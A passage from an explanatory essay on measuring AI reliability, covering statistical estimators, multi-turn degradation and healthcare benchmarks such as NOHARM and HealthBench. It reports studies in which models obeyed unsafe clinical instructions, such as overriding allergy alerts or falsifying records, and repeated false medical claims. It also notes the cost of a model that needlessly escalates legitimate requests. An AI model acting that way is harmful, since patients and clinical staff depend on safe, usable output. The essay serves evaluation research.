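Nobody knows $p$, so testers estimate pass^k from $c$ successes in $n$ trials:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all groups of $k$ trials that contain only successes. With 9 successes in 10 trials and $k = 8$, there are 45 groups of eight, and 9 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 0.20. The estimates are correct on average, although this one is lower than $0.9^8 = 0.43$. With 10 successes in 10 trials, the estimate would be 1.

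If a task has fewer than $k$ successes, the estimate is zero. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of its business tasks 20 times and avoids this problem by plotting $(c/n)^k$ instead, but this estimate is too high on average. For a task that succeeds 80% of the time, the true pass^8 is 17%, but the average estimate from 20 trials would be about 23%.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) presents a method that needs fewer trials. It models how success rates vary between tasks as a mixture of Beta distributions, then calculates pass^k and a confidence interval from the fitted distribution. For example, a single Beta(9, 1) distribution has a mean of 90% and gives a pass^8 of 53%. The estimate depends on the fitted distribution having the right shape, especially if $k$ is larger than the number of trials.

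For graded answers, *worst-of-k* is the lowest score among $k$ attempts. Suppose five letters for the same patient score 4, 8, 8, 9 and 9 out of 10. Their average is 7.6 and their worst-of-5 is 4. To estimate worst-of-2, a tester averages the lower score from each of the ten possible pairs, which gives 6.5. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, reports worst-of-k scores. When answers can only pass or fail, worst-of-k is the same as pass^k.

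All these formulas need independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that treat the test cases for one piece of code as separate attempts at writing it. A more common problem is making only one attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many studies report only pass@1, the plain success rate, and too often calculate it from a single run.

### More runs or more tasks

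Extra runs of the same tasks can't fully replace extra tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}\right)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and the other term is the luck of individual runs. Only the luck shrinks with more runs. For the second model in the table above, $\tau^2$ is 0.01 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.08, which gives these 95% confidence intervals:

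| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±5.9 points |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | ±2.8 points |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | ±2.1 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | ±2.0 points |

Running 800 different tasks once each estimates the average success rate almost as well as running 100 tasks an unlimited number of times. But single runs can't measure pass^8, the chance that a system succeeds on all eight attempts at the same task, so testing consistency still requires repeated runs.

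The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the work the model will do. Milletarì and Kundu warn that related or hand-picked tasks may need a different calculation, and that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix. Ten letters about the same patient are related, because a confusing record can spoil all ten. If $m$ tests share a source and their results have correlation $r$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)r$. With 30 patients, ten letters each and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 5.5, so the 300 letters give about as precise an estimate as 55 independent ones. The usual remedy is to calculate one result per patient and base the interval on how much those results vary.

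### Reworded requests

Two nurses may phrase the same request differently, and repeating one version word for word doesn't show how a model handles the other. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten: the original, three rewordings, three versions with an extra instruction that doesn't count towards the score, and three with a changed constraint or task (for example, "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words").

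A language model wrote the new prompts. A second model, given the code of IFEval's checking programs, then looked for faulty ones. When the researchers planted 900 faulty prompts, the second model caught 898.

Their measure, *reliable@k*, is the share of groups in which a model passes all $k$ prompts. They tested 46 models, including these three:

| Model | Original prompt | With 3 rewordings | With 3 extra instructions | With 3 changed constraints or tasks | All ten |
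|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5, the best model overall, still lost 18.3% of its original score. Qwen3-0.6B lost the most, 61.8%. The ranking also changed, with Gemma 3 27B moving from 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts to 7th on all ten.

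Only part of that fall comes from wording. Rewording alone lowered GPT-5's score by only 5.5 points, and "around 450 words" is a harder constraint than "at least 400". Any model also scores lower when it has to pass ten prompts instead of one. If GPT-5's failures were independent, its 95.9% success rate would give it about a 66% chance of passing all ten. Its actual rate was 78.4%, so its failures cluster on certain prompts. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester can compare the rewordings with the same number of runs of the original prompt.

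In a pilot with the small model Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied only the limit, producing 10,944 prompts. Even changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of them fail. A hospital that plans to change its limit from 150 words to 160 should run its tests again.

### Long conversations

A patient rarely gives a chatbot all the relevant facts in one message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this harms performance by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces they call *shards*. One of the instructions is a maths problem about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. A second model simulates the user, starting with the question of how long Jay will need and then revealing one fact at a time. A model that answers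 before it receives the fact about melting will say three hours, and must then correct its answer to five.

The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the facts in an instruction came one at a time. When the models got the same facts as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The test is lenient in that a model can attempt an answer several times, and the conversation ends as soon as one is correct.

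Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to unreliability. They define *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled. But four of their six tasks are pass-or-fail, so each score is 0 or 100. On those tasks, if a model succeeds on an instruction between two and eight times out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. A model whose success rate on an instruction drops from 100% to 50% would therefore seem to have lost no aptitude, whatever the cause.

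Newer models still lose accuracy this way, though somewhat less. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.14, Grok 4.5's by 0.16 and the much older GPT-4o's by 0.19. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), eight models lost an average of 36 points, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 85% or higher in every multi-turn coding test. Accuracy fell by a further 8 points when someone proposed a change to the task and the user rejected it.

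Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough and that the problem is miscommunication between user and model. Li and colleagues tested another explanation, that a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027. Scores rose by 0.22 when the model had to issue software commands but fell by 0.13 when it had to write code, perhaps because it needed its earlier drafts. For an operator, the size of the loss matters more than its cause, since patients will keep giving partial information.

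In the original study, repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn recovered only 15 to 20% of the loss. The researchers recommend asking the model to summarise the requests so far and starting a new conversation with that summary.

A model can also stop following a standing instruction as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* tests this in 50-turn conversations. With one constraint from the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when the user added constraints one by one. Most of the 11 models were small or medium-sized open ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%, 25% and 40% in the same three settings. When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its starting level, so restating an instruction might help.

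*SEQUOR* reports scores for single turns. If a model followed a rule on 95% of turns and its failures were independent, only 8% of 50-turn conversations would be free of violations. An airline that must never reveal a customer's data needs the violation rate for whole conversations.

Results from real conversations are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the test can't show how much of the drop comes from the conversation itself.

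### The Princeton reliability measures

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, split their four dimensions of reliability into twelve measures, which cover all of this except long conversations. They designed them for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools:

| Dimension | Test | Sign of a reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Same outcome, similar actions in a similar order, similar cost |
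| Robustness | Reword the request, rename data fields, make tools fail at random | Accuracy stays at its original level |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is | High confidence when it succeeded, low when it failed |
| Safety | Have a judge model look for broken rules | Few violations, and none of them severe |

Each robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. The score can miss changes in which tasks an agent passes. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks with the original wording and a different set of 80 with the new wording, it scores 1, although it may have passed as few as 60 tasks both times. *reliable@k* would detect this inconsistency.

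The overall predictability score is based on the *Brier score*. If $c_i$ is the agent's confidence on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

$$\text{predictability} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks. An agent that is 90% confident and fails loses 0.81 on that task, but only 0.01 if it succeeds. A hospital could use well-founded confidence to decide which letters a nurse should check. Small models may not be able to provide it. When Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B how confident it was, its answers separated successes from failures barely better than chance (0.549, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A method that reads the model's internal activations reached 0.757.

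Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 general-assistant tasks. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when requests were reworded.

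These results are somewhat noisy, and twenty-six is few tasks for detecting small improvements. Using only five runs also makes an erratic agent look slightly more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 for outcome consistency but will average 0.2.

### Weighing failures by harm

The choice of severity weights can change which system looks safer. In the Princeton safety score, a minor violation counts a quarter as much as a violation of the worst kind. Suppose two systems each write 1,000 letters to patients. System A makes 40 minor errors, such as leaving out the clinic's phone number, and system B states ten times the correct dose in five letters. A scores 0.990 and B scores 0.995, so B looks safer. If a hospital decides that a missing phone number is only a hundredth as bad as an overdose, A scores 0.9996, B stays at 0.995, and A is clearly the safer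 choice.

No statistical method can determine the right weights, so the hospital's doctors should set them before they see the results. A report should also give the number of failures at each level of severity, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which an airline and its customers might weigh differently.

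### What no failures in 300 trials can prove

Suppose the hospital checks 300 letters and finds no dangerous errors. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the letters are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 letters, the bound is about 1%, so a hospital that sends out 50,000 letters a year could still send 500 dangerous ones. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 letters without a failure. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

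Related test cases support a weaker claim. If the 300 letters come from 30 patients, and each patient's ten letters always succeed or fail together, the hospital effectively has 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%. If all 300 letters are about one patient, the result provides almost no evidence about other patients.

The bound also depends on how many errors the checker catches. If it catches only half of the dangerous ones, the bound for 300 independent letters doubles to 2%. When failures are rare and severe, it makes sense to have doctors read a sample of the letters that the checker passed.

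### Searching for failures

Random testing may never find very rare failures, so testers also search for them deliberately. They choose difficult patient cases, reword a request until the model gets it wrong, or use another model to search for weaknesses. A failure found this way proves that the model can fail and gives developers something to fix.

A failure found by searching doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the result depends on how hard the testers looked. If a model fails on one request in 1,000, a search through 5,000 random requests will find at least one failure more than 99% of the time. If it fails on one in 10,000, the same search will find one 39% of the time. Both searches could end with the same example, although one model fails ten times as often as the other. A search that learns from its near misses could find a failure faster, but would be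 even less informative about the rate.

Some of what a search finds is also due to chance. Li and colleagues replaced single replies in past conversations and recorded how each edit changed the final score. They then repeated the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations twice more, with the models' randomness set to its minimum. All three runs gave the same result (the edit helped, hurt or did nothing) in only 43 of the 60 conversations. A tester who finds a dangerous letter should therefore run the same request many times to see how often the error recurs.

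Testers can focus on risky cases and still estimate the overall failure rate if they know how common those cases are. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients take blood thinners. The hospital tests 200 letters for these patients and 100 for others, and finds eight dangerous errors, all in the first group. The raw failure rate is 8 in 300, or 2.7%, but this gives too much weight to patients on blood thinners. Weighting each group by its real share of patients gives an estimated rate of 0.2% (5% of 4%). Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the other 95% of patients, whose failure rate could still be as high as 3% because only 100 of their letters were tested, even though none failed.

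## Healthcare: patient advice, clinical notes and synthetic scans

A medical answer can harm a patient by leaving out information as well as by getting it wrong. A doctor who reads an accurate but incomplete answer has no obvious reason to look for what is missing. Good tests of medical answers therefore list beforehand what an answer should contain, so that they catch both omissions and mistakes.

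### Marking advice by the harm it could do

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, marks a model's replies in health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe things that a reply shouldn't contain. A judge model decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points from all the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points}}$$

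Suppose a patient on warfarin has a headache, missed last night's tablet and asks what to do. Criteria invented for this example might give 10 points for saying not to double the next dose, 5 for asking about bleeding, 5 for suggesting a call to the clinic, and −8 for recommending ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely. A reply that covers the dose and the clinic gets 15 out of 20, or 75%. If it also recommends ibuprofen, its score drops to 35%. Since a patient usually sees only one reply, HealthBench's worst-of-k scores matter as well as its averages.

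The percentage of points a reply earns is still a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The 75% reply lost its five points because it left out a question about bleeding, but a reply that included that question and left out the clinic would get the same score.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measure the danger more directly with NOHARM, a benchmark that assesses what could happen to a patient if a doctor did exactly what the model recommended and nothing else. They started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They chose 100, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed enough details that nobody could recognise the patients.

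Eight language models then proposed things a doctor might do in each case, both sensible and not. The team merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should do it, so a model that leaves it out makes an error of *omission*. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor shouldn't, so a model that recommends it makes an error of *commission*. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark actions where the error would cause severe harm, and an error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave that rating.

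The main score is an F1 score. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. Both weight each action by the harm at stake: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose the physicians want three things for a patient starting warfarin, namely a warning about bleeding (severe if missing), a blood test (moderate) and support stockings (mild). A model recommends only the test and the stockings. Nothing it says is wrong, so its precision is 1, but its recall is

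$$\frac{8+1}{24+8+1} \approx 0.27$$

and its F1 score is 0.43. Without the weights, it would get 0.80 for the same answer.

Wu's team tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

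Wu and colleagues also scored a doctor who does nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of the cases. The models' rates should be compared with that 37% rather than with 100%. By that standard, the worst model's 24.6% is a poor result, but the best system's 2.9% is still impressive.

The weights of 1, 8 and 24 are harder to defend. The team chose them because the ranking of the models stays stable around those values, which isn't the same as asking physicians how many moderate harms are as bad as one severe harm. The ranking is therefore fairly dependable, but a score of 0.43 has no clear clinical meaning. The share of cases with a severe error doesn't depend on the weights, so it is probably the better figure for a hospital.

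To grade each answer, one Gemini model matches it to the list of actions and a second corrects the matches. On 1,410 verdicts, the models agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78).

But the marking is strict about omissions. It often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it, and many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might take for granted. The marking may also be too lenient about errors of commission, because precision covers only recommendations that match a listed action, so a dangerous recommendation that isn't on the list doesn't lower it.

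NOHARM also tests whether models still give good advice when a case changes in ways that shouldn't affect the recommendations, such as an extra item in the medical history. Specialists picked ten such changes for each case, and every model did worse on the changed versions.

With these versions, the benchmark has 1,100 tasks, but results for versions of the same case have a correlation between 0.5 and 0.85. By the formula for correlated tests, the 1,100 tasks provide only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. The team accounts for this by resampling whole cases when it calculates confidence intervals.

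A prompt that asked for a complete answer improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because the tools' developers had already tuned the system prompts. A hospital that adds its own instructions to a finished product should therefore retest it with those instructions in place.

Wu and colleagues suggest that automated safety audits could become a standard part of regulatory clearance for software that supports clinical decisions. They caution that their harm rates come from a selected set of difficult cases and don't estimate how often patients would be harmed. A regulator would need some evidence connecting harm rates in the audit to harm in practice.

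Extending a test like NOHARM is expensive because physicians have to rate every action. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) replaces the physicians with a panel of judge models. It also covers psychological harm, economic harm and harm to the patient's autonomy, while NOHARM's physicians rated only medical harm. But models tend to miss the same things, and if no judge on the panel identifies the need for a bleeding warning, the test won't detect its absence.

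### When people use the advice

A good score for a model on its own doesn't show that a patient will benefit from it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, for instance whether to call an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models alone:

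| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the risk to the models' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information", which can be only part of the explanation. The same models identified a relevant condition almost every time when they had the full scenario. Most of that ability was lost in conversation, either because people left out important facts or because they didn't take in the answer. This resembles the steerability gap, where the model can produce the right output but the user doesn't end up with it. Better conversations would be of limited help in choosing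 a course of action, because the models alone got that right only 56.3% of the time.

These models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. Bean and colleagues' more lasting result is that tests with simulated patients didn't predict the failures they saw with real people. DischargeBench and many similar tests depend on simulated patients, so their scores need to be checked against human users before anyone relies on them.

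Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026. The researchers concluded that the product may fail to direct people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

Doctors seem to benefit more from using a model than the public does. In a second experiment with the NOHARM cases, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six patients. They could use only conventional resources for two patients, could also chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use anything for the other two. The order of these conditions varied between physicians. Plans scored higher when physicians had access to AI, but still lower than plans that leading models wrote alone.

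The transcripts show why physicians gained less from using an AI model than they could have. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included every suggestion, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4. That calculation somewhat overstates the value of combining them, because most errors on the test are omissions, so adding more items easily raises the score, whereas a real patient can't have every test that two advisers think of.

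The strict marking probably affects this comparison too. A physician writing to a colleague may omit routine follow-up, whereas language models usually include it. Both had instructions to be complete, but physicians would find it hard to change their habits for only six cases.

### Whether a safety reminder changes behaviour

The easiest way for an operator to try to prevent unsafe output is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works when someone tells a model to do something harmful, such as override an allergy alert or falsify a record. Each case ended with two unsafe options and two safe ones. In some runs, the prompt included a short reminder to verify or escalate instead of going ahead if an option was unsafe for the patient or against policy.

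The study, which *Communications Medicine* published in September 2026, had 601 cases. The researchers made 501 of them from 50 templates and based the other 100 on real discharge recommendations. In one of these, the patient's record asks for repeat blood tests within a week, and the model is then told not to arrange them, to reduce the workload. Twenty models answered every case ten times under each set of conditions, which produced about ten million outputs. These are the shares of potentially harmful choices:

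| Cases | Without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 501 synthetic cases | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| 100 cases from hospital records | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The reminder helped in both groups. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that it helped 19 of the 20 models. The overall rate fell by 6.5 points, much closer to the 3.4-point fall for the synthetic cases than to the 22.1-point fall for the hospital cases, because there were five times as many synthetic cases. If half the cases had come from hospital records, the same results in each group would have lowered the overall rate from about 29% to 16%.

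Omar and colleagues think the models did worse on the hospital cases because real text is ambiguous and makes unsafe requests look routine. The difference could also come from the requests themselves. A model might go along with skipping a follow-up visit because it sounds less serious than forging a document. A tester could separate the two explanations by putting the same unsafe request into both kinds of case.

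The researchers also varied the social pressure in the request, on the model of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. An order from a superior had the largest effect, but it was small. Without a reminder, models made harmful choices 16.0% of the time under such an order and 14.3% of the time with no added pressure. So most of the harmful choices would have happened anyway, and the reminder made more difference than the pressure did. (The exact figures are doubtful. The preprint puts the rate for every type of pressure at 16.0% or lower, yet gives an overall average of 16.6%, which is impossible.)

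The results are also less precise than they seem. The published confidence interval for the fall, 6.4 to 6.5 points, treats the ten million outputs as independent. But they come from 50 templates and 100 records, so a new set of cases could easily give a fall of a different size.

The multiple-choice format may also have made the reminder more effective. The reminder tells the model to "verify or escalate", and the safe options were things like confirming an allergy or escalating for guidance, so it comes close to naming the answer. An open-ended task would be a harder test. The order of the options may matter too. Nearly all the harmful choices were option A (15.0% of outputs without a reminder, against 1.6% for option B). If the unsafe options always came first, as the paper's description suggests, some models may have favoured the first option. That would raise the rates of harmful choices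 with and without the reminder, but it wouldn't explain the difference between them.

The study's biggest gap for an operator is that every case contained an unsafe request, so a model that escalated everything would get a perfect score but be useless on a ward. Suppose a hospital's model receives 1,000 instructions a day, of which ten are unsafe. At the study's average rates, the reminder would prevent about 0.65 harmful choices a day. If it also made the model query 5% of the legitimate instructions, staff would have to handle about 50 needless queries a day. That might still be worth it, but the hospital needs to measure both harmful choices prevented and needless queries, so its test should include ordinary requests, with and without the reminder.

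One good answer is also weak evidence that a model will answer well again. In Nordqvist's account of the journal version, 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs gave the same category of response every time. The rest varied, some of them between safe and harmful choices. The 80.4% includes groups in which the model made the harmful choice all ten times, so it isn't a pass rate.

Warnings have a similar effect on false information. According to Medical Economics (2025), an earlier Mount Sinai study gave six models 300 physician-designed cases and found that they repeated or elaborated on made-up diseases, lab values or signs in up to 83% of them. A cautionary prompt reduced the rate but didn't eliminate the problem. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger test in which nine models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes and social media discussions.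 A cautionary prompt takes little effort to add and is worth having, but a hospital that must always prevent a particular action should block it in software.

### Invented and missing statements in notes

When a model drafts a note from a recorded consultation, a clinician can check each sentence of the note against the transcript to find anything the model invented. The clinician can also go through the transcript sentence by sentence to find anything the note left out.

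Pimenta (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reports the results of such a check across 18 combinations of prompts and workflows. (Pimenta works at Tortus AI, a London company that makes this kind of software.) Clinicians also decided whether each error was major, meaning that it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it:

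| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

There were nine times as many omissions as inventions, but the omission rate was only a little over twice the invention rate because omissions were measured against the transcript, which is much longer than the note. Inventions were more likely than omissions to be major, as Reyes also reported for discharge summaries, but major omissions still outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one.

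A rate per sentence also sounds more reassuring than a rate per note. If inventions were independent, a note of 30 sentences would contain at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-0.0147)^{30} \approx 0.36$$

The true figure is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult consultations. Clinicians sign whole notes, so a hospital should ask what share of notes contain at least one major error.

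These rates depend on the prompts and workflows. The team refined both, which brought major errors below published rates for human note-taking. That is encouraging, but the published rates come from other studies, which may have defined major errors differently. It would be more convincing if the same clinicians marked human and machine notes from the same consultations without knowing which was which.

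### Easy words and missing warnings

A patient leaflet has to be easy to read and keep the important facts. The shorter warfarin letter, which met its reading level but left out the bleeding warning, was an invented example, but the same problem occurs with real models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on patients' questions about lung and breathing problems. Grok 4.1 wrote the shortest answers, with the lowest estimated reading level. Its answers were also less often clinically acceptable, and they less often included complete warning signs or *safety-netting* (telling patients what to watch for and when to get help).

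*Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* found that the models with the most readable answers weren't the ones with the most clinically useful answers, in either English or Chinese.

Both studies compare different models, which differ in many ways besides reading level, so neither shows that simple language causes omissions, as both papers acknowledge. A direct test would have one model rewrite the same leaflet at several reading levels and check each version against a list of facts that must be kept. For warfarin, a doctor might list the dose, the time to take it, the rule about missed tablets, the drugs to avoid and the signs of bleeding. If the grade 9 version keeps all five but the grade 6 version keeps only three, lowering the reading level has removed information the patient needs. The hospital can use the grade 6 version if it keeps all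 five as well.

I expect the result to vary with the facts being conveyed. "Take one tablet every evening" is already simple, whereas a list of drugs to avoid contains long names that raise the Flesch–Kincaid grade. A model that has to lower the grade can do so by dropping the sentences that name those drugs.

The Hong Kong study also shows why a test in one language isn't enough. The typical problem in the English leaflets was advice that didn't fit local health services, while in the Chinese leaflets it was recommendations for additional therapies that nobody had verified.

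### Synthetic chest X-rays

Researchers generate artificial X-rays mainly to train diagnostic software. Privacy rules make real scans hard to share, and scans of rare diseases are scarce, so a generator that could draw a requested disease without copying a real patient's scan would be useful. In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) tested 11 image models on realism, agreement with the prompt, privacy and usefulness for training. They trained nine on 237,388 chest X-rays with text descriptions and used the other two, which were existing X-ray models, unchanged.

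For the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the team replaced the usual network with RadDino, which had learned from 838,000 X-rays. For the match to the prompt, they used an X-ray version of CLIPScore. They also reported *precision*, here the share of generated scans that closely resemble real ones, and *recall*, which shows how much of the variety of real scans the generator covers. These are the results for five of the models:

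| Model | FID (lower is better) | Match to prompt | Precision | Recall | High re-identification risk | Accuracy of trained classifier (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sana | 54.2 | 0.695 | 0.674 | 0.614 | 22% | 0.76 |
| Pixart Sigma | 60.2 | 0.697 | 0.666 | 0.522 | 22% | 0.76 |
| LLM-CXR | 71.2 | 0.319 | 0.782 | 0.041 | 21% | 0.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 118.9 | 0.326 | 0.536 | 0.473 | 25% | 0.76 |
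| FLUX.1-dev | 122.4 | 0.036 | 0.420 | 0.008 | 10% | 0.73 |

LLM-CXR produces the most convincing individual scans, but they cover almost none of the variety in real X-rays, so one measure of quality isn't enough. The prompt had almost no effect on the scans from FLUX.1-dev, one of the largest models. This may reflect its training more than the model itself, because the team retrained the small models in full but trained only a small add-on for most of the large ones.

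### How a good average hides rare diseases

Sana had the best FID overall, but its score was very different from one finding to the next:

| Finding in the X-ray | Sana's FID |
|---|---|
| None (healthy) | 44.6 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 49.8 |
| Pneumonia | 99.5 |
| Collapsed lung | 142.0 |
| Fracture | 172.3 |
| Other disorders of the lung lining | 199.5 |

The overall figure of 54.2 is close to the one for healthy scans because common findings dominate the set. A simplified example shows how far this can go. Suppose one number describes each scan. Healthy scans average 0, scans of a rare disease average 10, both have a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of real scans show the disease. A generator draws perfect healthy scans and ignores every request for the disease. The whole real set then has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the one-number version of the FID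 gives

$$(0.5-0)^2 + (2.4-1)^2 \approx 2.2$$

For the diseased scans alone, the same formula gives $(10-0)^2 + (1-1)^2 = 100$. The overall score looks fine even though the generator produced no scans showing the disease.

Dutt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.947 between how common a finding was in the training scans and how well the models drew it. They conclude that the models mostly reproduce the common findings. They are probably broadly right, but the FID may exaggerate the pattern. It tends to be too high for small sets, even if every picture is perfect, and a rare finding appears in few of the 5,034 test scans. Part of the difference between the FID scores of 44.6 and 199.5 could therefore come from the size of the sets. A tester could measure this by scoring a second batch of real scans, with the same number for each disease, as Lyu and colleagues did when they ran their extractors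 on real photographs.

It would also help to have a radiologist check whether each generated scan shows the disease in the prompt. This would give a control success rate for each disease, which is easier to understand than an FID of 199.5 and doesn't depend on the size of the set in the same way.

### Usefulness and privacy

To test whether the synthetic scans were useful, the team trained a classifier on 20,000 real scans, then on the same scans plus 20,000 synthetic ones. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random scan with a disease above a random scan without it. The average AUC rose from 0.73 with real scans alone to 0.76 with added synthetic scans from either Sana or Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID is more than twice Sana's. Adding scans from FLUX.1-dev did not improve the average.

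So realism, at least as the FID measures it, is a poor guide to how useful synthetic scans are for training. Classification of some rare findings improved too. For the other disorders of the lung lining, which had the worst FID, the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.77 with Sana's scans but fell to 0.65 with those of another model, Lumina 2.0. An average improvement can therefore hide a loss on the disease a hospital most wanted help with.

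The larger training set added 20,000 synthetic scans to the original 20,000. The comparison doesn't include a set enlarged with 20,000 more real scans, though the team had plenty left over. Testing that would show how much a synthetic scan helps compared with a real one. For a hospital with no more real scans, the published comparison is the relevant one. The benefit also depends on the task, and Dutt and colleagues found synthetic scans of limited use for training models that write radiology reports.

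Privacy is the main reason for generating scans, and the results are worrying. The team took 2,000 training scans and used each model to generate ten pictures from each scan's description. A separate network then estimated the probability that a generated picture and the original scan came from the same patient. For 10% to 25% of the scans, depending on the model, at least one of the ten pictures scored above 0.85, the threshold for high risk.

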